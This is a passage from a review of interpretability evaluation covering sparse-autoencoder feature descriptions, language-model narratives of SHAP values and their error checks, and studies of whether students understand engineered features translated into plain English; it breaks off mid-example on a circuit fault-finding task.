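A scorer can apply a description correctly and still not know which feature it belongs to, because different features can share a description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analyzed 722 features that experts had described by hand, from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

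McCann also measured this in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits. The description supplies 6.65 of them on average, leaving 2.85. Since $2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$, a reader who knows the description is still in effect choosing among about seven features.

These descriptions may all be true. In their notes, the experts recorded details that the short labels left out. For example, one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra and another in several languages. Detection cannot reveal the problem because it scores each feature separately. Two features with the same description that are active on the same test passages must get the same score.

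The 82% figure probably overstates how common this is, because 13 of the 15 most frequent descriptions concern singular or plural words, so the collection has an unusual number of similar features. The descriptions also average just three words. McCann expects descriptions written by language models to repeat at least as often, but did not measure this. The model-written descriptions that Paulo and colleagues print are much longer, so exact repeats should be rarer, although two long descriptions can be equally vague.

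McCann's main remedy, discrimination scoring, compares each feature with others that are active on much of the same text. For each pair, the scorer receives one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second. It should rate the first passage as more likely to match the first feature's description. Suppose one feature responds to "don't stop" and another to "bus stop". The description "the word 'stop'" fits both passages, so the scorer has no basis for choosing between them, and the description scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann describes the procedure but has not tried it.

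A simpler remedy is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the description. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. But this penalizes only identical wording, so changing one description to "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score without making it more specific.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A description can also be accurate for a feature that training did not create. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of these models with random numbers in place of the trained weights, and on the models as they were before training. As a control, they also used the trained models but replaced the numbers representing each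 input token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider for the smallest model.

This is likely because a random network still processes each word consistently. The word "small" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the network always transforms them by the same random rules, so the autoencoder can find a feature for "small". The team shows one such feature from a randomized network. In its three strongest passages, it activates only on the word "small", although its description refers to adjectives of size in general. In the noise control, "small" enters as different numbers each time, so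 the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find.

A high average fuzzing score is not evidence that a network has learned anything interesting. The score may still be right, because "activates on the word 'small'" may be a perfectly accurate description. Scores do fall when the autoencoder is left untrained. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.55 in that case, compared with 0.76 for a trained autoencoder.

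Heap and colleagues recommend reporting results for randomized networks as a routine comparison, along with some measure of how abstract the features are. They tried a simple one, the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages that falls on token $t$. The entropy is 0 bits if all of the activation falls on "small" and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which is expected if features there depend more on meaning than on single words. In the randomized models, it generally stayed lower.

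The noise control also had features with high entropy, so high entropy isn't enough on its own. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that the features responded to many different words in a way that their descriptions predicted.

### Failures that single scores miss

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people look for errors that the scores didn't reflect. Their software covers 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored for detection, fuzzing and similarity to the activating passages. Three researchers familiar with sparse autoencoders each spent about two hours inspecting features and sorting them into five categories. A classifier then extended each researcher's labels to all the features.

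One researcher found a feature that activates on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. A developer who used the first feature to find words starting with "sta" would miss every "state". The descriptions were faithful and each feature looks reasonable by itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares the two. Such pairs seem rare, since the three sessions placed only 57, 18 and 42 features in this category.

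"Noisy" features, which activate on passages with nothing in common, were far more common. In all three sessions, more than 40% of the features fell into this category. To test whether scores alone would have found them, the team compared the results with labels that one team member had assigned to 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. An automatic rule based on the scores and on the similarity between features identified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% as well explained. The researchers' sessions identified between 67% and 87%. The rule passed features with an average score above 0.35, although guessing scores 0.5 on these tests, so a stricter cutoff might have caught more.

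The human sessions compare less favorably with the automatic rule over all five categories. Kim and colleagues measured macro-F1, which combines missed and false assignments in each category and weights the categories equally. The automatic rule scored 0.36, and the individual sessions scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41. The labels the researchers assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, but those the classifier extended to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three people's labels gave 0.62, mostly because more of the 233 features then had a label from someone who had looked at them.

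Kim and colleagues suggest comparing similar features side by side and having several experts review the difficult cases. They also advise studying the passages before reading any description. One researcher read the descriptions first and later changed three labels to "well explained". The team attributes these changes to the influence of the descriptions.

### Comparisons with human labels

When people have already labeled the data, researchers can compare features with those labels directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for features of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their method looks for the features that best match a human label, such as "striped belly" for a bird. It scores a match by F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the images that activate the feature have the label)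 with recall $R$ (how many of the images with the label activate the feature):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose one feature is active on half of the striped bellies, a second is active on the other half, and neither is active on anything else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Together they match the label exactly, so their combined F1 is 1. The method therefore starts with the best feature, looks for another that covers the remaining images, and stops when adding features no longer improves the score.

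A feature could match the label "striped belly" only because striped birds often appear against the same background. To test for this, the team created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain belly and a striped one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they evaluated, only label matching and this test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so the team recommends a moderate number of features.

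This method scores a feature only against existing labels, so it misses any pattern that nobody has labeled. It also tests the feature, not a written description, so someone would still have to check that the description agrees with the matching label.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions. People rated the descriptions against a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a description of what activated the feature. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A description could still be vague despite this agreement, because a person who reads a passage containing "don't stop" might also give "the word 'stop'" the top rating.

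If shuffled descriptions score much lower, a high score shows that a language model can predict a feature's activity from its description, at least on passages like those in the test. It does not show that the network uses the feature for what the description suggests, or that a person would understand the description. The people in this study rated how well a description fitted a passage, but they did not have to predict which new passages would activate the feature.

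## Turning feature importance scores into prose

A description of a learned feature is a hypothesis about when the feature is active. A paragraph about SHAP values is easier to check because anyone can compare it line by line with the existing values. The writer still has to decide which features to mention and whether to suggest reasons for the values or only report them.

### From a list to a paragraph

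*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which GPT-4o writes narrative explanations of a model's predictions and then, with a different prompt, grades them. Other software calculates the SHAP values, and GPT-4o only puts them into words. Zytek explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that this gives the language model fewer opportunities to introduce errors.

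The prompt for one house has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Help users understand a prediction by turning its explanation into a readable narrative |
| Definitions | What each of the following parts contains |
| Explanation | Two entries with two numbers each: living area in square feet (2,090 and 16,382.07) and size of the second floor (983 and 16,216.99) |
| Format | Each entry gives a feature's name, its value and its SHAP value, in that order |
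| Context | The model predicts house prices |
| Output | Only the narrative, with nothing before or after it |

In GPT-4o's description, the living space of 2,090 square feet raises the predicted price by about $16,400, and the second floor adds about $16,200. GPT-4o rounded the numbers, added dollar signs and joined the two facts in one sentence. Only the context line in the prompt shows that 16,382.07 is an amount of money. For a model with many features, the software sends only those with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative.

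To get a particular style, a user writes three to five sample narratives for other predictions, and the software adds them to the prompt. In one example, the explanation lists a neighborhood called Ocean View (+12,039) and a construction date of 2018 (+3,204). The sample narrative attributes an above-average price to the "prime location" and recent construction, but an above-average price can't be inferred from the list. The two features add $15,243, and if the unlisted features subtracted $20,000, the predicted price would be below average.

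The software can also generate more samples by having GPT-4o write new narratives. It keeps those with perfect grades for everything except length, where a nearly perfect grade is enough.

### The grader

The grader scores four properties of each narrative:

| Measure | What it covers | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether all the values, contributions and directions in the text are correct | 0 or 1 | 4 |
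| Completeness | 0 if a feature is missing, 1 if only some values or directions are missing, 2 if nothing is | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | How closely the style matches the user's samples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | Number of words per feature | 0 to 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o grades the first three measures five times each, and the software takes the averages. Conciseness needs no language model. A narrative of $L$ words about $n$ features, with an ideal limit of $m$ words per feature, gets a 4 if $L\le nm$ and a 0 if $L\ge 2nm$. Between these lengths the grade is

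$$S=4\left(2-\frac{L}{nm}\right)$$

With a limit of 10 words per feature, a narrative about three features gets a 4 if it has up to 30 words and a 2 if it has 45. The total is

$$G=4A+2C+F+S$$

where $A$, $C$ and $F$ are the grades for accuracy, completeness and fluency. The maximum is 16.

This total allows good style to make up for a false statement. An accurate narrative that omits one value, matches the samples perfectly and has 45 words scores 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 12. A narrative that reports the wrong direction for one feature, but covers everything, matches the samples and is short, also scores 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any narrative that scores below a threshold and showing an ordinary chart instead. That would work better with a separate minimum for accuracy, or if users gave accuracy a much higher weight, which they can already do.

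To test the grader, the team wrote and hand-graded 50 narratives for accuracy and 50 for completeness. With the first accuracy prompt, the grader regularly missed a wrong direction if the values were right. It also marked accurate narratives as inaccurate when they left out some values. With the completeness prompt, it often missed that a narrative had left out a whole feature. The team added instructions about these cases and had GPT-4o reason step by step before grading. With the final prompts, its grades matched the human grades on 96% of narratives in both sets.

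That figure is probably too high for new narratives, because the team adjusted the prompts on these same sets until agreement reached at least 95%. The accuracy set also had only 16 narratives with errors, and the final grader passed one of them.

### Style against accuracy

Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 narratives about houses, mushrooms, PDF files and students, using nine small datasets with different writing styles. The table gives the weighted grades, with a maximum of 4 for each measure:

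| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| One hand-written, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Without samples, GPT-4o got the facts right but wrote too much and in the wrong style. Adding samples fixed the style but made it somewhat less accurate. Zytek described the same trade-off to MIT News, saying that more style guidelines made errors more likely.

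The averages in the last row apparently leave out the weakest datasets. In the team's own breakdown by dataset, the accuracy grades for the two best settings average about 3.2 across the nine datasets, not 3.8. The last row may therefore not be the best compromise, as it appears to be, and the generated samples may have helped less than the table suggests.

Some of the low grades were the grader's mistakes. One set of narratives about PDF files got 0 for accuracy, probably because they used phrases like "large total size" and the grader had no information about what size is normal. In another case, a narrative correctly reported from the SHAP values that broad gills and a lack of odor raised the predicted chance that a mushroom was poisonous, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have relied on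 information about mushrooms from its training instead of the SHAP values.

A fluent narrative isn't necessarily accurate, either. When the team gave the same task to Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, its narratives averaged 3.91 for fluency and 0.98 for accuracy.

### Choosing which reasons to give

Explingo chooses features by the size of their SHAP values. People explaining things to each other usually choose differently, for example by leaving out what the listener already knows. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built this kind of choice into a system for students in online courses. A neural network uses 45 features from a student's first five weeks of clicks to predict whether the student will pass. The system uses three methods in place of SHAP. One is LIME, which approximates the network near one student with a simpler model. The other two search for changes that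 would alter the prediction or for features it depends on.

A language model then works in two steps. The first prompt has instructions for selecting reasons, based on one of eight approaches, most of them from philosophy and social science. Under one theory, the model looks for causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control, and under another, it looks for causes that the student doesn't already know about. The second prompt has the model turn the selected reasons into short feedback about the goal, the student's progress and what to do next.

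Selecting reasons this way can produce better advice but a less complete explanation. If a prediction depends mostly on two missed weeks at the start of the course, the student can no longer change that. Advice to attempt more quizzes might be more useful, but it could mislead the student about why the model predicted a fail.

The prompt also affects how much the model adds. Swamy and colleagues graded the selected reasons with yes-or-no questions, including whether the analysis relied only on the results of the explanation method. When they prompted the model to contrast what happened with what could have happened, between 45% and 65% of its texts passed this test, depending on the explanation method. When they also instructed it to rephrase the question first, over 98% passed. GPT-4o did most of this grading, after agreeing with human experts on about 95% of a smaller set of answers.

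The team then showed explanations to 114 university students recruited online and told them to treat the explanations as feedback on their own courses. The students preferred an iLLuMinaTE text 89.52% of the time. However, each choice was between three iLLuMinaTE texts and one ordinary explanation, so a student who picked at random would have chosen iLLuMinaTE 75% of the time. The students still clearly preferred iLLuMinaTE, but less strongly than the 89.52% figure alone implies.

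Students also picked an action to take the following week. Swamy and colleagues simulated these actions by raising the matching features in the data, which improved predicted performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. This result shows how the prediction model responds to different inputs, but it is not evidence that the advice improves learning, because no student took the actions.

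### Checking a narrative against its numbers

A more direct check than an overall grade is to extract every factual claim from the narrative and look it up. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use one language model to write the narrative and another to extract each feature's value, the direction of its effect and its place in the order of importance. The second model does not see the SHAP values. Ordinary code then compares its output with the original list and calculates, separately for values, directions and order,

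$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of features reported correctly}}{\text{number of features for which the text gives this information}}$$

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, add a measure of how much of the explanation the text covers. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{share mentioned}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ and $M$ is the set of features that the text mentions.

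Here is an invented example. A model gives the average student a 60% chance of passing and one particular student a 52% chance, for these reasons:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Classes failed in the past | 2 | −12 points |
| Going out with friends, from 1 to 5 | 4 | −8 points |
| Family support | None | +6 points |
| Absences | 3 | +4 points |
| Weekend drinking, from 1 to 5 | 1 | +2 points |

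The left column below is a faulty narrative about this student:

| Narrative | Check |
|---|---|
| The model gives this student a 52% chance of passing. | Correct |
| The most important factor is going out (5 out of 5), which lowers the chance. | Wrong value (it is 4) and wrong order (it is second). The direction is correct. |
| Two failed classes come second and lower it too. | Wrong order (they are first). The value and direction are correct. |
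| The lack of family support, in third place, lowers it further, | Wrong direction (it adds 6 points). The value and order are correct. |
| because nobody at home checks the student's homework. | Added cause. Nothing in the list supports or contradicts it. |

Two of the three values are right, so value accuracy is 67%. Direction accuracy is also 67%, because the text gets the effect of family support backwards. Order accuracy is 33%, because swapping two features counts as two errors. The share mentioned is (12 + 8 + 6) / 32 = 81% despite these errors, so a high share does not mean that the text is correct. The sentence about homework affects none of these scores.

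The extraction step seems reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 narratives from lists with shuffled SHAP values, and the check found errors in all of them. The researchers, who knew about the check, also wrote 60 narratives by hand from the correct lists. The check flagged eight of these, and seven turned out to be wrong or ambiguous.

A list of errors can also help a language model correct a narrative. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives from a DeepSeek model, chosen as the worst of four batches. About 30 contained at least one error. One had all three numerical errors from the invented example, with a wrong value for going out, a wrong direction for weekend drinking and two features in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was then told which features had which kind of error, but not the correct answers, and rewrote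 the narratives using the original list. The number of faulty narratives fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

He and Martens also tried having another copy of the language model review the text and suggest ways to make it more coherent. With this reviewer, at least 25 narratives were still faulty after two revisions. The reviewer sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to match common sense.

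### When the numbers go against common sense

Language models tend to get a feature's direction wrong when the correct direction seems implausible. In one of He and Martens's cases, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, as in the invented example, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tested this tendency by reversing the sign of every SHAP value in the prompt. Depending on the model, between 15% and 31% of the directions in the narratives still matched the original values, whereas almost none would have if the models had followed the prompt. The models had in effect changed implausible signs back. In the narratives about students, this happened most often with past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage.

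Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call such errors plausible falsehoods. They had five language models explain 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission, with three main features per narrative. The table gives the accuracy of each model:

| Model | Values | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
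| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied values fairly reliably, but the two small ones got more than a fifth of the directions wrong. In 86% of direction errors, the text presented a feature that favored the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The small models did this with more than half of the favorable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that the stronger models released since then should make fewer such errors. But even at 98.6% accuracy, about 17 of the 1,200 directions would be wrong, so up to 17 of 400 people could receive a false reason.

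Prompting a model for reasons that the list doesn't contain can encourage these errors. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed toward passing, but the models were still prompted to explain why these students had to take remedial classes. Part of the reason was the researchers' very low threshold, which assigned classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing. Two of the models instead described good features as bad ones, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties.

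Such errors can also affect one group more than another. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favor, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model would not prevent this, because the error comes from the years of experience.

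### Causes that the scores do not contain

A SHAP value shows how much a feature moved a prediction, but not why. Many narratives include a reason anyway, often because the prompt includes a request for one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for short suggestions about why each feature might matter. In their example about a football award, the SHAP values support the claim that committing many fouls lowered a team's predicted chance, but the explanation that people dislike aggressive play comes from the language model.

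*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded Explingo, even rewarded such additions, giving its top mark for "context-awareness" to narratives that explained what may have caused a contribution. Explingo's grader has no such measure, but the team hopes to add reasons in future. For a house built in 1930, they suggest, the narrative could explain that older houses cost more because of their better materials and unique history. That may be true, but the old houses in the data may instead happen to stand in expensive neighborhoods, in which case the SHAP value would be the same and the reason would be wrong.

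Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues looked for an automatic way to catch unreasonable causes. They tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to each of $N$ tokens in turn, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

A sentence whose tokens each had a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 causes to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it did not rise consistently in the narratives with reversed SHAP values, probably because the language models generated plausible-sounding causes for implausible effects. Even a perfect version of this test would only show that a cause is believable, not that it explains what the prediction model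 learned.

Some of the causes that language models add involve information the prediction model never had. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained their model on student data that excluded health. They stated this in the prompt but included each student's health in the background information. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poor health, and in nearly half of these mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. When the researchers changed only the health label to "bad", mentions rose from 2% to 44%. A student who read such a narrative might try to challenge the decision on medical grounds, although health had played no part in it.

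### Having software report the numbers

One way to prevent misreported values is to have ordinary code, rather than a language model, write them. NEURON, which explains predictions of death among intensive-care patients with heart failure, uses code to write the sections that list the main features, their values and their effects. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, then writes an overall interpretation based on these sections, the patient's notes, a medical vocabulary and a table of clinical thresholds.

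Mentioning a feature again proved easier than reporting it correctly when Chandrasekaran and colleagues regenerated the text 30 times from the same patient data. On average, the features mentioned accounted for 94% of the total SHAP values that the team required the text to cover. But only 72% of the required features appeared with the correct name, value and direction.

In the team's main result, the narratives scored 0.807 and a plain text version of the SHAP values scored 0.558. An LLM judge gave these scores and no clinician took part, although the study calls the measures "human-aligned". The difference comes mainly from usefulness and "sensemaking", which measures how well a text organizes facts into an interpretation, so a plain list was unlikely to score well on it. The narratives and the plain text were nearly equal in faithfulness to the model's inputs, at 0.761 and 0.753.

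In the sample narrative, the interpretation links high blood urea and low urine output to particular heart and kidney problems, and attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. A doctor might well agree with these medical hypotheses about the patient, but the SHAP values describe only the prediction model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model added information found in none of its sources, despite strict rules in the prompt. A smaller model sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving two heart drugs when the data showed the opposite. The team recommends using the narratives alongside SHAP charts, not in place of them.

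### What a correct narrative inherits

All these checks assume that the SHAP values are correct. A narrative can pass them all and still mislead the reader, because it has the same limitations as SHAP.

In the housing data behind Explingo's example, the living area above ground includes the second floor. Removing the house's 983-square-foot second floor would therefore also reduce this area from 2,090 to 1,107 square feet. SHAP divides the credit between the two features, and the narrative accurately reports that the second floor "adds" about $16,200. A homeowner could easily mistake this for the price of a second floor. The same sentence would be misleading if a person had written it, but a list of numbers labeled "SHAP contribution" at least looks like it needs interpreting.

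Some features have no readable names. NEURON's best prediction model uses 32 numbers that summarize the patient's medical codes, and no single number has a meaning that anyone can state. The software therefore combines them into one item before writing the text. Adding these numbers improved predictions in most of the models tested, so the narrative can't explain part of what makes the predictions better.

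A feature with a formula at least has a correct description, but these checks don't test whether the narrative matches it. For example, one TSFRESH feature measures how closely a student's average mouse clicks follow a straight line. A language model might write that a sharp increase in clicking raised the student's chance of passing by 6 points. The direction, size and order could all match the SHAP list, but there may have been no sharp increase, because the feature's value doesn't depend on how steep the line is.

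## Whether people understand engineered features put into plain English

A plain-English description can replace words that a reader doesn't know, but the quantity they describe may still be unfamiliar. For example, the Featuretools name `MAX(assessmentsmerged.CUM_COUNT (assessment_type))` uses unfamiliar words for a familiar quantity, the number of assignments a student has submitted. In their talk about student data, Tang and Bosch translate another feature from the Open University data, `SUM(studentVle.date)`, as "Adds up all the dates a student clicked on any course material". The words are ordinary, but hardly anyone has added up dates before or would know what the total means.

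The data record dates as days from the start of the course, so the sum can at least be calculated. A student who opens three pages on day 10 gets 30, and so does a student who opens one page on day 30. The total combines how much a student clicked with how late in the course the clicks came, and that combination has no everyday name.

Zytek and colleagues make this distinction between readable and understandable features in their taxonomy. For example, "log(humidity)" is readable but would generally not count as understandable.

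Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for rating individual features, using data from 1,440 people. It covers whether readers think they know what a feature means, how it is measured and why anyone would use it for the prediction. It has separate items for knowing what a feature measures and knowing whether a value is high or low. In one example, a loan applicant is rejected because of a credit score of 56.95, on a scale from 18.4 to 118.65. Most adults know what a credit score is, but few could tell whether 56.95 is a bad one. The questionnaire measures perceived understanding, so a reader who wrongly believes they understand a feature still gets a high score.

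### Students' ratings of translated features

Tang and Bosch published the first of two experiments on translated features in 2024. They recruited 199 college students, whose mean age was 29.6. Most had little or moderate knowledge of machine learning. The features came from the Open University records and from logs of 115 engineering students who used tutoring software. Each participant completed 20 tasks, predicting how well other students had done. The tasks were split evenly between the two datasets and between expert and automated features. Participants also rated how interpretable each feature was on a five-point scale.

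Tang and Bosch do not say who wrote the translations or mention a language model in either the talk or their later article. Their experiments are therefore evidence about plain-English wording in general, not about how well language models write it.

The students rated the expert features as more interpretable, as did the six researchers in Bosch's earlier survey. The difference was statistically significant (p < .001), but the test statistics in the talk do not show how large it was on the five-point scale. The automated features predicted slightly better. On the Open University data, a model using Featuretools features had an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.789 for one using expert features.

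Tang and Bosch then looked for what made a feature clear:

| Property of the feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of raw data | Test scores were clearest and mouse-wheel movements least clear (p < .001) |
| Number of layers of calculation | Ratings differed significantly (p < .001) |
| Type of calculation | Running totals and proportions were clearest (p = .004) |
| How often the students met the same calculation in the survey | No correlation with ratings (0.009, p = .983) |
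| How common the words are in everyday language | No correlation with ratings (−0.029, p = .837) |

The type of data seems to have mattered most. In their abstract, Tang and Bosch describe the effect of statistical methods as relatively minimal, even though the differences were significant.

The result for common words is the most relevant to language models, because the easiest thing for them to do is replace technical terms with everyday ones. The descriptions with the most common words did not get the best ratings, which suggests that familiar words are not enough to make a feature clear. This fits the example of the added-up dates. Students know what a test score is and have some idea what a high one implies, but they have no such idea about movements of a mouse wheel, however simple the description.

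The result is weaker than it looks, though. A correlation of −0.029 with a p-value of .837 implies a sample of roughly 50 features. With so few, the true correlation could easily be 0.2 or −0.2. The translations had also removed most of the technical vocabulary, so there may have been little variation left to measure. No group saw the raw names, which students would very probably have rated much lower. The experiment found that once a description is in fairly plain words, making the words more common does not obviously help.

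The result for repeated calculations is weaker still. By the same reasoning, its p-value implies only about eight types of calculation. A single survey also gives people little time to get used to a new quantity. People can learn to use odd quantities, such as the body mass index, if they meet them often enough and see what different values go with.

At least one translation in the talk was also wrong. The feature `MIN(assessmentsmerged.PERCENTILE(score))` ranks every test score against the others and then takes the student's lowest rank. The translation starts with the student's lowest score but then "ranks it by the number of related clicks compared to their peers", although the formula contains no clicks. A correct version would be "how the student's lowest test score ranks among all the test scores", which is also easier to read. Another translation, of the feature about changes in forum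 clicks, could describe three different calculations.

These errors affect what the ratings mean. Students who gave the clicks sentence a low rating may have found the feature unclear or noticed that the sentence makes little sense, while those who gave it a high rating had understood something other than the feature. Part of the gap between expert and automated features could come from poor translation, and better translation might narrow it. The ratings can't be used to tell how much, because nobody tested whether the students could work out a feature's value.

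### Predictions with translated features

In their second experiment, Tang and Bosch recruited 179 college students in the United States, who saw the translations but not the raw names. The students saw a table with five features of another student, such as an average assessment score of 98, and predicted whether that student had passed. They then saw the model's prediction and decided again. In later rounds they also saw which features were important to the model and a chart of SHAP values. Tang and Bosch had chosen feature sets that gave the models similar accuracy, between 70% and 75%, so that no type of feature had an advantage.

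The table gives the averages per student. The first three rows are numbers of rounds:

| Measure | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Rejected a correct prediction | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Initial trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.11 | 2.70 |
| Changed from disagreeing to agreeing with the model | 14.1% | 22.4% | 17.6% |
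| Decision time in seconds | 31.8 | 23.3 | 25.1 |

The article reports some of these numbers inconsistently. According to one chart's description, Featuretools features had the most accepted errors, but the text gives a higher figure, 2.41, for expert features, which agrees with the statistical model. Another chart's description lists trust scores of 3.11 for TSFRESH and 2.70 for Featuretools. The table swaps these scores because the statistical model implies the reverse. For rejected correct predictions, the averages for TSFRESH and expert features differ by 2.54, but the model's estimate of the difference is only 0.73. Both differences are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

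The number of rounds is also unclear. Tang and Bosch compare the averages with 36 rounds in total, 9 with wrong predictions and 28 with correct ones, which add up to 37. However, the first three rows of the table add up to 12 for each type of feature. The likely explanation is that each student had 12 rounds per type, about 9 with a correct prediction and 3 with a wrong one. That matches the models' accuracy of up to 75%, and it makes the errors much more frequent than "2.41 out of 9" suggests:

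| Estimated share of predictions that students accepted | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 90% | 80% | 62% |
| When the model was wrong | 80% | 78% | 60% |

On this reading, the students agreed with the model most often when they saw expert features, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected only about 20% of its wrong predictions, compared with 40% when they saw TSFRESH features. They made more correct decisions with expert features mainly because the model was usually right. Someone who always agreed with it would have been right in 9 of the 12 rounds, more than the average student was with any type of feature.

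Tang and Bosch expected students to accept more wrong predictions with automated features, because people may see a computer's complicated output as objective, but students accepted fewer. Tang and Bosch suggest that familiar features made students overconfident that they understood the model, so they checked less carefully. Students spent longest on expert features, which doesn't obviously fit this explanation, although Tang and Bosch see the extra time as a possible sign of deeper thought.

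Another explanation is that the participants and the model made the same mistakes. Anyone who sees that a student has an average score of 98 will expect a pass, and the model will predict one. If that student failed, the participant counts as having accepted a wrong prediction, even if the prediction didn't influence them. The figures for changed decisions support this explanation. Participants who first disagreed with the model switched to its prediction least often with expert features, so much of the agreement seen with those features probably existed from the start.

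The comparison of wrong predictions may also depend on very few cases. Each type had four sets of features, with apparently three rounds per set, so the three rounds with a wrong prediction could all come from the same set. One misleading example could then account for much of the difference between 2.41 and 1.81. The result for rejected correct predictions is based on more rounds, about nine per type.

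Either experiment is hard to apply to descriptions, mainly because expert and automated features differ in more than their wording. An expert picks quantities that already make sense to people. Even in plain English, TSFRESH's quantities were less clear and less convincing than the expert's. The experiments can't show how much the plain English helped, because every group received it. The sample TSFRESH translation in the second article was also inaccurate where it referred to "the last 5 actions".

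### Language-model explanations and short expert ones

Better text might have helped these students more. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations from language models with short ones by experts, and measured what people could do afterwards. The explanations described a strategy rather than a feature, but the strategy was defined exactly in code, as an engineered feature is.

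The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. A participant can add power at one point, and whether the lightbulb comes on shows which group of gates contains the fault. The best test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If $p$ is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from a test, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

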